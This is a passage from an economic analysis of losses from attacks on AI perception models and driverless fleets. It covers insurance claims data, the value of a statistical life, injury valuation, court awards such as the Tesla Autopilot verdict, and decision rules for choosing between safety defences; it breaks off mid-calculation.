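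An operator's own records are more useful for estimating how often incidents happen than how much they cost. A company can have hundreds of small incidents without ever having had the expensive one that accounts for most of its expected annual loss. Peters and Eian used 12 weeks of security data from 110,924 machines in 23 organisations. Security staff had linked a machine to an incident in only 0.134% of about 950,000 weekly records, but that still gives nearly 1,300 cases for learning what precedes an incident. The study does not model the size of losses.

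For an attack on a trained model, it is usually better to build the loss from parts the operator can measure, as in the poisoning example, and to use surveys for ordinary costs such as investigators and lawyers. Averages taken from other sources need checking even when the category seems to match. Allianz Commercial's *Companies Experience Sharp Increase in Business Interruption Losses* (2026) puts the average business interruption claim above €850,000. These interruptions accompany property damage, often from fires and explosions, and replacing a burnt-down warehouse takes much longer than replacing a model.

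### What insurance claims leave out

Insurers have a financial reason to record losses carefully, so claims are in some ways better evidence than survey answers. But claims data record what the insurer paid, which may be less than the firm lost. Suppose many firms face the losses in the expert's example, and each has a policy with a €100,000 deductible that pays up to €2 million above it. One loss in eight would fall below the deductible and produce no claim, and about 15% would be recorded as €2 million, however large they were. The average payment would be about €800,000, while the average loss is €1.33 million.

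Claims involving AI are also hard to find. According to Allianz Commercial's *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026), insurers may file them under cyber, product liability, crime, or directors' and officers' liability, which covers claims against a company's managers. AI ranks second among business risks in Allianz's 2026 survey, but it would not rank among the 20 largest causes of loss in current claims data. Hinton adds that most insurers are not yet set up to track these claims. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large grey area where AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

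Allianz Commercial interprets the confirmed losses as a small part of the true total. Misfiling certainly makes the recorded total too low, but by an unknown amount. As an insurer, Allianz also stands to sell more cover if companies worry about AI. Until insurers review and label old claims, an analyst should treat the recorded total as a minimum and not multiply it by a guess.

The company now sorts AI losses into four types:

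| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The AI system's own output causes the harm | A driver-assistance system allegedly misses a vehicle in the blind spot |
| Related | AI matters, but the loss comes from management, law or other parties | Shareholders sue over exaggerated claims about AI |
| Accelerated | Criminals use AI to attack or defraud | A deepfake video call persuades an employee to transfer money |
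| Dependency | Something else fails, and reliance on AI makes it worse | The retailer's warehouses switch to paper |

None of these types is specific to attacks on trained models. A collision caused by a doctored road sign would presumably count as a direct loss, as would an accident with no attacker. "Accelerated" covers attacks that use AI rather than attacks on it. According to the FBI, AI-related cybercrime cost Americans $893 million in 2025, but if that was mostly fraud with AI tools, the figure does not help estimate the loss from a poisoned model.

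Whether a loss produces a claim depends on the policy. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (Romanosky and Robinson, RAND, September 2026) examines the policy documents that insurers file with US regulators. According to the summary of its findings in Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, some insurers exclude AI losses and some explicitly cover them, but the largest group does neither. A policy that doesn't mention AI losses may still pay for them, but a dispute is more likely. A disputed loss may take years to appear in the claims data, and the settlement may reflect the strength of the lawyers' arguments as much as the size of the harm.

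AXA XL has offered cover for the poisoning of training data since late 2024, so useful claims records may eventually appear. Other insurers are retreating from AI risks, which Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, treats as a problem for policymakers to fix. The retreat is also a problem for analysts, because if insurers exclude more AI losses, recorded claims could fall while losses rise.

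Lawsuits and incident reports do not fill the gap. RAND found that 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Neither collection is a sample of sabotage against cameras, cars or freight yards.

### Injuries in other insurers' files

Cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury and leave it to motor, product or general liability insurance. The wording varies, so an analyst who uses cyber claims has to check the exclusions in the underlying policies. Where the exclusion applies, if a hacked car injures someone, there may be a cyber claim for the investigation and a motor claim for the injury, possibly with different insurers.

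Liability policies are changing as well. In January 2026, optional exclusions for bodily injury caused by generative AI took effect. They come from Verisk's ISO, which writes standard wording for insurers and is unrelated to the standards body behind ISO/SAE 21434. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. The exclusions may not affect a driverless car's perception model, which classifies camera images rather than generating content.

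A low number of injuries in cyber claims is therefore weak evidence that attacks on trained models rarely hurt people. In the earlier example of a hire car that hits a pedestrian, the insurer's €80,000 share of the settlement would probably be recorded as a motor claim, and the record would mention the printed pattern only if an investigator had found it.

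## Putting a price on death and injury

A model that counts everyone's losses has to include a pedestrian's death even if the operator pays nothing for it. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the usual weight for trading off lives against money. Governments have used it for decades to decide which junctions to rebuild and which safety rules to adopt.

### From €600 to €6 million

Suppose 10,000 people each face a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in a collision this year, and each would pay €600 to remove that risk. On average, one of them would otherwise die. Together they would pay

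10,000 × €600 = €6 million

to prevent one expected death, so the VSL for this group is €6 million. Dividing one person's payment by the risk it removes gives the same figure: €600 ÷ 0.0001 = €6 million.

The money buys a lower risk of death, and nobody knows in advance who would have died. If the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody in the group would have died and a 26% chance that two or more would have.

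Economists derive the VSL from a person's choice between safety and wealth. Take someone with wealth w and a probability p of dying this year. Let A(w) be how well off the person is if alive with that wealth, and D(w) the value the person places on leaving it to heirs. The expected total is (1 − p) × A(w) + p × D(w). For a very small cut in risk, the payment per unit of risk that leaves this total unchanged is

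VSL = (A(w) − D(w)) ÷ ((1 − p) × A′(w) + p × D′(w)),

where A′ and D′ are the gains from one extra euro in each case. The top of the fraction is what the person loses by dying, and the bottom is what an extra euro is worth on average. Richer people usually have more to lose and gain less from an extra euro, so their VSL is higher.

The formula applies only to small changes in risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* assumes that payments rise in proportion to risk, so someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk would pay $5,000 to remove a risk of five in 10,000. The department accepts that this assumption fails once the payment is a large share of a year's income. At €600 per one-in-10,000 risk, a person would have to pay €600,000 to remove a one-in-ten risk, which is more than most people have.

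Until the 1970s, US agencies valued a death by the victim's expected earnings, so they counted a retired person's death as costing almost nothing.

### Evidence from wages

Safety is not sold directly, so researchers infer its price from choices people make about risk. The most common method compares wages. If one job carries an extra annual risk of death of one in 10,000 and pays €600 more per year than an otherwise identical job, the workers' value of a statistical life (VSL) is €6 million. Real jobs also differ in many other ways, such as skill, region and comfort, so researchers use statistics to isolate the effect of danger on wages.

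The US value comes from such studies. In 2013, the US Department of Transportation identified 15 that used a complete national count of deaths at work and averaged nine of them. In 2012 dollars, the nine estimates range from $7.2 million to $12.8 million and average $9.1 million. The department rejected two other studies because it considered their results, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, "implausibly high". Including them would have raised the average to $12.7 million. The department may well have been right to exclude them, but the official figure depends partly on its judgment of what was plausible.

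Workers may also misjudge the danger. People who take dangerous jobs may mind risk less than others do, although studies that follow the same person from one job to another reduce this problem. Some workers take a dangerous job because they can't find a safer one, so their wages reflect their limited choices. Applying the result to other people is also difficult, because a pedestrian hit by a hacked car, unlike a roofer, never agreed to the risk and wasn't paid for it.

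### Evidence from surveys

Analysts can instead ask people what they would pay for a small cut in risk. A survey can describe the exact risk the analyst is studying, such as a collision with a driverless car, and can include children's parents and retired people, whom wage data miss.

Survey answers are hypothetical, and people find tiny probabilities hard to think about. Suppose respondents would pay €300 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death and €400 to remove a risk twice as large. The first answer implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of €3 million and the second €2 million, so the survey designer's choice of risk changes the result. The US Department of Transportation notes that the amounts people say they would pay have not consistently risen in proportion to the risk.

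### Official values

The United States relies on wage studies, while the British and EU values draw mainly on surveys.

| Authority | Value per death | Price year |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| UK Department for Transport | Roughly £2 million | Early 2020s |
| European Commission, transport handbook of 2019 | About €3.3 million (EU average) | 2016 |

The British and EU figures include some lost output and medical costs as well as what people would pay for safety. The American figure excludes those costs, so the gap is slightly wider than it looks. Higher American incomes explain part of the gap, and the different methods probably explain much of the rest.

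The American figure was $9.1 million for 2012. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a web page now updated to 2026, gives the values for each year since. To update a value, the department multiplies it by the growth in prices and the growth in real incomes:

new value = old value × (new prices ÷ old prices) × (new incomes ÷ old incomes)^ε.

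The exponent ε is the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Published estimates range from about 0.5 to more than 1.5, and the department uses 1. An analyst should make the same adjustment before using the EU's 2016 figure. For example, if prices had since risen by 30% and real incomes by 10%, €3.3 million would become €4.7 million. The €6 million in the example above lies between the European and American values, and also suits a model of a hire-car fleet.

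The choice between these values can decide whether a project goes ahead. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Riesenberg, 2026) works through a hypothetical bridge that would separate a road from a railway at a crossing where seven people died in ten years. At $13.7 million per death (the value for 2024), preventing 0.7 deaths a year is worth $9.6 million, and drivers save time worth another $0.4 million a year. After discounting, ten years of benefits are worth $57 million, and the bridge costs $41 million. With a value per death near the British one, the benefits would be about a third of the cost.

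Discounting matters for lives as well as money. The department recently revised its discount rates, and Riesenberg applies 7% a year to all benefits. At that rate, a death prevented ten years from now counts for about half as much as one prevented today. An operator comparing a quick software fix with a sensor that lasts ten years should state which rate it uses.

### Changes in US policy in 2026

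In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine-particle and ozone pollution. It argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "false precision and confidence", according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The EPA did not announce a lower value per life to replace the one it had been using, which was about $11.7 million according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*.

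An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetizing an effect is different from not considering it. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that the agency still puts dollar figures on companies' costs, which are also uncertain, and spends only six lines on that uncertainty. Their reply is convincing, because doubt about how many people a pollutant kills is a reason to give a range. Leaving the lives out of a total that includes costs in dollars amounts to valuing them at zero.

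In February 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance, which had included a calculation that valued the life of anyone under 18 at $26 million, twice an adult's, and returned to one value for all ages (Federal Register, 2026). The evidence for doubling came from four surveys, two of them outside the United States and none about product safety. The calculation also halved the value of a person's life when they turned 18. The transport department likewise uses one national value regardless of the victim's age or income.

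### Pricing injuries

Few studies measure what people would pay to avoid each kind of injury. The US Department of Transportation therefore values injuries as fractions of the value of a statistical life (VSL). The fractions are based on researchers' estimates of how much healthy life people typically lose to injuries of each grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, counting a year in poor health as part of a healthy year. The last column multiplies each fraction by the 2025 VSL.

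| Worst injury | Fraction of VSL | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 |
| 6, unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14,200,000 |

Suppose stickers on a stop sign cause a driverless car to pull out in front of another car. The driverless car's passenger dies. In the other car, the driver has a serious injury, one passenger a moderate injury and another a minor one. The fractions add up to

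1 + 0.105 + 0.047 + 0.003 = 1.155,

and 1.155 × $14.2 million = $16.4 million. The death accounts for 87% of the total.

Each person gets only one fraction, for their worst injury. If the driver has a serious leg injury and a moderate wrist injury, only the 0.105 for the serious injury counts, because the fraction for each grade already reflects that injured people usually have several injuries.

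The analyst then adds costs that the VSL leaves out, such as ambulances, damaged cars and traffic delays. *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from FMCSA, the US agency that regulates trucks and buses, includes these costs and puts the average cost of a crash involving a large truck at $15.2 million if someone dies, $327,000 if someone is only injured and $49,000 if nobody is hurt, in 2023 dollars. The injury average is low because most injuries are minor. An analyst who used it for the driver with the serious leg injury would underestimate the cost by more than $1 million.

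The agency also adds lost productivity to the full VSL for each death, which may count some future income twice. This double counting is unlikely to change the ranking of fatal crashes, but it could matter in a close decision about whether a protection is worth its price.

The fractions can also be used to replace the €150,000 placeholder in the earlier example of a pedestrian with a broken leg and a lasting head injury. If the worst injury is grade 3 and the VSL is €6 million, the replacement is 0.105 × €6 million = €630,000. The loss to everyone rises from €290,000 to €770,000, and the defence that halves the rate of such collisions saves €38,500 a year instead of €14,500, though it still saves the operator only €6,000. Even €630,000 may be too low for this pedestrian, because the scale mainly grades the threat to life and the fraction averages lasting injuries with ones that heal.

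### What courts and settlements have charged

The loss an operator records after a death or injury is what it pays, which can be far from the official value. The largest award so far in a case about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, followed a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla at about 62 mph when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

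In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensatory sums are Tesla's 33% share of the jury's full figures, which were about $59 million for the death and $70 million for the injury.

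The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut Tesla's bill from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending after the July 2026 briefs.

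The other well-known case ended in a settlement. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by General Motors' Cruise. The taxi braked but ran over her, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Welch (2024), in *GM's Cruise Pays More Than $8 Million in Robotaxi Settlement*, puts the payment at $8 million to $12 million. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars later that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. The settlement was only a small part of Cruise's loss, as in the earlier example of the operator whose fleet the regulator suspends.

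| Harm | Amount | US official value, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides' death | $59 million (Tesla's share: $19.5 million) | $14.2 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million (Tesla's share: $23.1 million) | At most $8.4 million |
| Cruise pedestrian's injuries | $8–12 million | At most $8.4 million |

The jury awarded more for the injury than for the death, which is impossible under the official fractions. A court may do this partly because a survivor can need care for decades. *Potential Damages in Heavy Truck Crashes* (Miller, 2013) reports care plans costing $6 million to $9 million or more for people with severe brain and spinal injuries, before any payment for lost earnings or lost quality of life.

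These cases are a poor sample. Miller found that US jury awards for wrongful deaths averaged only $3.6 million in 2004–2010, well below the official VSL. Three-quarters of the awards were $3.0 million or less, so a few large ones pulled up the average. Many cases also end in secret settlements. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled a lawsuit over another fatal Autopilot crash in September 2026 on undisclosed terms, and that it usually settles this way shortly before a trial. None of these cases involved an attacker, and a jury might put most of the blame for an attack on the attacker or on an operator that ignored a known weakness.

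### Why the two figures differ

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths before anyone knows who is at risk. A court acts after a death, when the victim is known, and must decide who was at fault and what they owe.

Compensation for a death is mostly money for the survivors. A parent who earns €50,000 a year might take out €500,000 of life insurance because that is what the family would need. The same parent might pay €600 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of €6 million. The two choices are consistent because the insurance replaces income, while the €600 reduces the parent's risk of dying. An ordinary court award is closer to the insurance payout than to the VSL.

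The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages exist to punish wrongdoing and that Tesla did nothing to deserve them. Whether or not the award was justified, the $200 million is a judgement on Tesla's conduct and doesn't measure the harm to Benavides or Angulo.

An analyst should therefore use expected legal payments for the operator's own losses and the VSL for the loss to everyone.

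### The Ford Pinto memorandum

The most notorious use of a price on life is in a 1973 Ford memorandum, which Mark Dowie's 1977 article "Pinto Madness" in the magazine *Mother Jones* made famous. Many people believe Ford used the memorandum to decide that compensating burn victims was cheaper than fixing the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when hit from behind.

Two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, wrote the memo for the US road safety regulator, which was considering a rule about fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks across the industry. It was not specifically about the Pinto, which had already been on sale since 1970, or about rear-end collisions. "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), by the legal scholar Gary Schwartz, gives this account. Schwartz's correction does not clear Ford of blame for the Pinto's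 design.

| Benefit of the rule | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |

At $11 per vehicle, the rule would have cost $137 million, which seemed far too expensive. The value of $200,000 per death came from the regulator and was mostly lost earnings, with only $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. With the other figures unchanged, any value above about $690,000 per death would have made the rule worthwhile. Today's American VSL is worth about $2 million in 1973 prices. The memorandum is therefore at least as good an example of the harm from setting the price of a death too low as of the harm from setting one at all.

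Operators still have reason to worry about how such a document would look in court. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who has worked on the VSL since the 1970s, ran experiments with mock jurors and reported in 2000 that they tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety measure against lives. Using a higher value per life did not protect the company and could raise the award. Companies therefore have a bad incentive to make the same trade-off without writing it down, which may be the safest course legally.

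### The dispute over pricing lives

Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a lawyer, made the best-known case against pricing lives in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that lives are not goods for sale, that wages in dangerous jobs are weak evidence of what people would freely choose, and that a statistical life is still a person who dies. Viscusi and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend the VSL, mainly on the grounds that every limited safety budget implies some price on life and that a stated price is easier to challenge than a hidden one.

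An operator can make some decisions without a price on life, for example by first setting a limit on the risk of death. But if it has to choose between two measures that protect different numbers of people at different costs, its choice will imply a price, or at least a range. The impact scales used for cars also contain exchange rates between deaths and money that nobody chose.

Ackerman and Heinzerling are right that a dollar total tends to leave out whatever nobody has priced, and the EPA's 2026 decision shows how easily this can happen. Viscusi also opposes that decision, warning in an email quoted in Carrier Management (2026) that dropping the valuation of risks to life would "undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations".

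Some of the hostility to the VSL comes from its name, which people hear as the worth of a human being. In "Euthanizing the Value of a Statistical Life" (2010), the economist Trudy Ann Cameron proposed replacing it with willingness to swap other goods for a tiny reduction in risk, such as one in a million. A VSL of €6 million then becomes €6 for a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of death, which is much harder to mistake for the price of a person. The US Department of Transportation agrees that the old term causes misunderstanding but keeps it because researchers and other agencies use it. An analyst writing for managers can give both versions. Renaming the VSL does not address Ackerman and Heinzerling's objections, though, because the number in the calculation stays the same.

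The link between VSL and income is a more serious problem. If VSL rises in proportion to income, an operator that used local values would count each death prevented by protecting its cars as worth twice as much in a rich district as in one with half the income. Agencies avoid this by using a single national value, but the problem returns between countries because richer countries usually set higher values.

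Sunstein has argued that a single value can harm poor people if they have to pay for the extra safety, since they might rather spend the money on food or rent. This is a fair objection to a rule that makes everyone's car more expensive, but it applies much less to pedestrians, who pay nothing towards the security of a passing hire car. An operator whose cars endanger bystanders therefore has good reason to use one value everywhere it operates.

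A third worry is that values from small risks may not apply when an attack kills many people at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a sabotaged update kills 100 of the one million people who use or walk near a fleet's cars. Each person's annual risk is 0.01 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in a million. That is small enough for the VSL to apply, and the expected loss is one death a year, or €6 million. The formula breaks down when one person faces a large risk, such as a test driver in a car known to be compromised, and that is a separate issue from many people dying on the same day.

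People may consider 100 deaths in one attack worse than 100 separate deaths, but the evidence is mixed. When Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes surveyed people about safety on the London Underground in the 1990s, most did not want to spend more per life on preventing large accidents than small ones. But a large attack can cause fear, close roads and end public support for driverless cars. The analyst can add those losses separately, which is clearer than raising the value of each death by an unexplained amount.

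Almost all the evidence behind the VSL concerns accidents and illness, whereas an attacker may kill on purpose. Many people think murder is worse than a fatal accident, and they may fear it more than its probability alone would justify. In a survey that Viscusi published in 2009, respondents valued preventing a death from terrorism nearly twice as highly as preventing one from a natural disaster, but about as highly as preventing one from a traffic accident. The survey gives little support for using a higher VSL for attacks on cars, although a single survey cannot settle the question.

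Part of the disagreement is about what the VSL should measure. If it measures the victim's loss, it should be the same for deliberate and accidental crashes, because the victim loses as much in both. The attacker is responsible for the additional wrong in a deliberate crash. Someone who thinks an operator has a special duty to protect people from murder could reasonably spend more on preventing it, but should show that choice as a separate weight so that others can see it and disagree.

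## Choosing when money and safety point to different measures

An official value of life settles the choice between two protective measures only for people who accept that value. Operators and regulators also use other decision rules, which can lead to different choices from the same estimates.

Suppose a company with a fleet of driverless hire cars can fund only one of two defences, each costing an illustrative €1 million a year. Defence A protects the server that sends out software updates, so an attacker cannot use it to disable the fleet. Defence B adds a radar that brakes the car when the camera model misses a pedestrian.

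| | Operator's loss prevented per year | Deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | €2.0 million | 0.01 |
| Defence B | €0.3 million | 0.20 |

The operator's losses exclude compensation for deaths, so no death is counted twice. B's figure for deaths already allows for any crashes that the radar's false alarms would cause.

Measure A saves €1.7 million more, and measure B prevents 0.19 more deaths. The two are equally good at a break-even value of €1.7 million ÷ 0.19 = €8.9 million per death prevented.

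| Decision rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Add up all the benefits in euros | A at €6 million per death, B at €13 million |
| Ask managers for trade-offs and score the options | Depends on their answers |
| Put safety first and use money only to break ties | B |
| Meet a safety limit, then compare money | Depends on the limit |
| Cut risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate | B, and A as well if the cars can have both |
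| Discard any option that another beats on every count | Both remain |
| State the break-even value and stop there | Left to the managers |

### Adding everything up in euros

At €6 million per death, measure A is worth €2.06 million a year and measure B €1.5 million. At €13 million per death, B is worth more, at €2.9 million a year compared with €2.13 million for A. An analyst could defend either choice by citing a government that uses the corresponding value per death.

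The result also depends on whose losses count. If €0.8 million of the loss that A prevents is profit that would otherwise go to rival firms, A saves only €1.2 million in an analysis that counts everyone's losses. The break-even value drops to €4.7 million, so B is the better choice even at €6 million per death.

The main objection to a single total is that the gains and the risks go to different people. Choosing A over B makes the operator €1.7 million better off but adds 0.19 expected deaths a year among people on the street. At €6 million per death, €1.14 million would compensate them for the extra risk, and the operator could pay that and still gain. A therefore passes the test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers. But the test doesn't require anyone to pay, and pedestrians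 will probably receive compensation only if a car hits them.

### Asking managers for trade-offs

An analyst can also work out the decision-maker's own rate instead of using an official one. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the method in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another, and describes 12 common mistakes in setting one.

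The analyst first fixes a range for each harm. Here, the ranges are €0 to €2 million saved and 0 to 0.2 deaths prevented. The manager then says how much it matters to move from one end of each range to the other. These answers are called swing weights. If the manager gives both swings 100 points, each weight is 0.5 after scaling them to add up to 1, and the scores are

A: 0.5 × (2.0 ÷ 2.0) + 0.5 × (0.01 ÷ 0.2) = 0.525,

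B: 0.5 × (0.3 ÷ 2.0) + 0.5 × (0.2 ÷ 0.2) = 0.575.

B scores higher. The manager has treated €2 million and 0.2 deaths as equal, which values a death at €10 million. With only 80 points for deaths, that value would fall to €8 million and A would score higher.

A presentation from INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, calls this weighted sum the most common model in the field and lists failing to use swing weights as a mistake. The example shows why, because a manager who says that money and safety are "equally important" has not specified how much of either. If the analyst kept the equal weights but set the range for deaths at 0 to 1, the value of a death would fall to €2 million and A would be the clear choice.

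Asking the manager the same question in several ways can reveal inconsistent answers. Suppose the manager would give up €1.2 million to prevent 0.1 deaths, but only €50,000 to prevent 0.01. The first answer implies €12 million per death and the second €5 million. The analyst should show the manager this conflict before using either answer.

These scores also treat a steady loss and a rare, ruinous one as equal if their averages match. Multi-attribute utility, the fuller version of the method, includes the manager's attitude to risk. For two harms, a common form is

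u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and the manager's answers determine k₁ and k₂. This form assumes that the manager's attitude to gambles on one harm doesn't depend on the level of the other.

The last term drops out if the manager doesn't care whether the two harms happen together. The analyst can test this by asking the manager to compare two imaginary coin tosses. In the first, heads means a year with both a heavy loss and a death, and tails means a year with neither. In the second, heads means only the loss and tails means only the death. Each harm has a 50% chance in both tosses, so if the manager prefers one toss to the other, the last term has to stay. This matters for trained models because one sabotaged update could both kill people and stop the fleet.

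The method has two main weaknesses. The weights come from whoever answers the questions, and the people at risk on the street are rarely asked. The result can also depend on the formula. Kujawski's *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* uses the women's figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics to show that several widely used models can rank the same competitors differently from the same information, even without uncertainty.

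### The weights in an oil-drilling model

*A Graphical Adversarial Risk Analysis Model for Oil and Gas Drilling Cybersecurity* gives its weights in full: 95% for casualties and 5% for cost. Its figures are meant only to be plausible. The cost scale runs from zero to $10 million, and the human scale is 1 if there are no casualties and 0 if there are any. An event with casualties therefore counts the same as a loss of

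0.95 ÷ 0.05 × $10 million = $190 million.

The percentages alone don't reveal this figure. If the cost scale had ended at $1 million, the same weights would have implied $19 million.

In one of the model's decisions, an uninsured rig is drilling in risky conditions, such as bad weather, but no attack has happened. Stopping for a day cuts the chance of casualties from 0.4% to 0.04%. At $190 million per event with casualties, that reduction is worth 0.0036 × $190 million = $684,000. Stopping also raises the expected cost by $800,000, from $60,000 to $860,000. This is more than the safety benefit, so drilling on is the better choice under the model. Stopping would be better only if an event with casualties were valued at more than $222 million.

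The $860,000 appears to count the cost of stopping twice. It includes a fixed $300,000 for holding the rig, plus losses from a table in which stopping costs money even when nothing has gone wrong. Without the $300,000, the break-even value is $139 million and the rig should stop.

The human scale also does not depend on the number of victims, which could reverse the choice between A and B. Suppose A prevents crashes that kill one person each, while B's 0.2 deaths come from a 0.2% annual chance that a sabotaged model kills 100 people. Treating dollars as euros, A is worth €2 million + 0.01 × €190 million = €3.9 million, and B is worth €0.3 million + 0.002 × €190 million = €0.68 million. The operator would choose A, although B prevents 20 times as many deaths.

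### Safety first

An operator can refuse to trade lives for money at all. It then chooses the measure with fewer expected deaths and considers money only if the expected deaths are equal. Under this rule, the operator chooses B. Philosophers call the rule lexical priority, because a dictionary likewise orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same.

It would still select B if B prevented only 0.0101 deaths a year, which is 0.0001 more than A. The operator would then give up €1.7 million a year to prevent one more death every 10,000 years on average, or €17 billion per death. That money could pay for other safety measures that save far more people.

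Exact ties are also so rare that money would almost never affect the choice, even when the difference in deaths is much smaller than the error in the estimates. Ties become common if the analyst uses levels instead of numbers, but this can defeat the purpose of the rule. If a single death already counts as "severe", both defences prevent severe harm, so they tie on safety and the analyst chooses A on money.

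Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories with strict priorities risk becoming irrelevant, absurdly demanding or paradoxical when a harm is only probable. The €17 billion is an example of an absurd demand. Limiting the priority to deaths that are certain to happen would make it irrelevant here, because neither defence prevents such a death.

If an operator compromises by ignoring very small chances of death, its choice can depend on how it groups its decisions. Suppose it ignores any annual risk below one in 10,000, and a part that costs €50 a year would cut each car's annual chance of killing someone by one in 20,000. If the operator decides car by car, it ignores that reduction. If it decides for 1,000 cars together, the parts would prevent 0.05 deaths a year for €50,000, or €1 million per death prevented, which is below typical official values of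 life.

*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends priority theories and argues that they can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. It starts from the hard-to-reject claim that a person's life should not be sacrificed for the trivial pleasures of others, however many would benefit. The case for giving safety strict priority over an operator's budget is weaker, because the budget also pays for wages, repairs and other protections.

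### A safety limit before costs

A limit gives safety priority only until the limit is met. Suppose attacks on the fleet would now cause 0.30 deaths a year. Defence A would reduce this to 0.29 and defence B to 0.10. If the limit is 0.15, only B is acceptable. If it is 0.30, both are acceptable and A is the better choice financially. If it is 0.05, using both defences together is not enough, and the operator has to find another measure or take cars off the road.

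Rios Insua and colleagues use constraints in a similar way in their cybersecurity model. They discard any set of protections that breaks the law or exceeds the budget, then choose the remaining set with the highest expected utility. A limit on deaths could be another constraint.

British regulators set a limit on risk as well as comparing costs. According to the UK government, a framework from 1988 divides risks into "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable". The framework began in the nuclear industry. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, later consulted on using it elsewhere and found no area where the criteria would cause difficulty. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* states that a CBA cannot justify an intolerable risk.

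A limit can let small errors decide the outcome. With a limit of 0.10, B just passes, but it would fail if the current risk were 0.31 deaths instead of 0.30, and no analyst can estimate attacks that precisely. Once an option is under the limit, preventing more deaths doesn't count in its favor unless another rule applies.

It also matters whether the limit applies to the whole fleet or to each person. If the 0.30 deaths are spread evenly over a million people, each faces an annual risk of about one in 3.3 million, but if they all fall on 300 mechanics and test drivers, each faces one in 1,000. HSE assesses risk for hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to the hazard, so its approach would identify the higher risk to the mechanics and test drivers.

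A limit also puts a price on life. Tightening it from 0.30 to 0.15 makes the operator switch from A to B, which costs €1.7 million and prevents 0.19 deaths. That is again €8.9 million per death prevented, although whoever set the limit may never have calculated that figure.

### Gross disproportion

British law requires employers to make many risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may refuse a measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

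HSE turns this into a calculation. The analyst divides the net cost of a measure by the value of the harm to people that it prevents. If the result is above a "disproportion factor", which is at least 1 and rises with the risk, the operator need not take the measure. Savings to the operator reduce the cost. At €6 million per death, the ratio for B is

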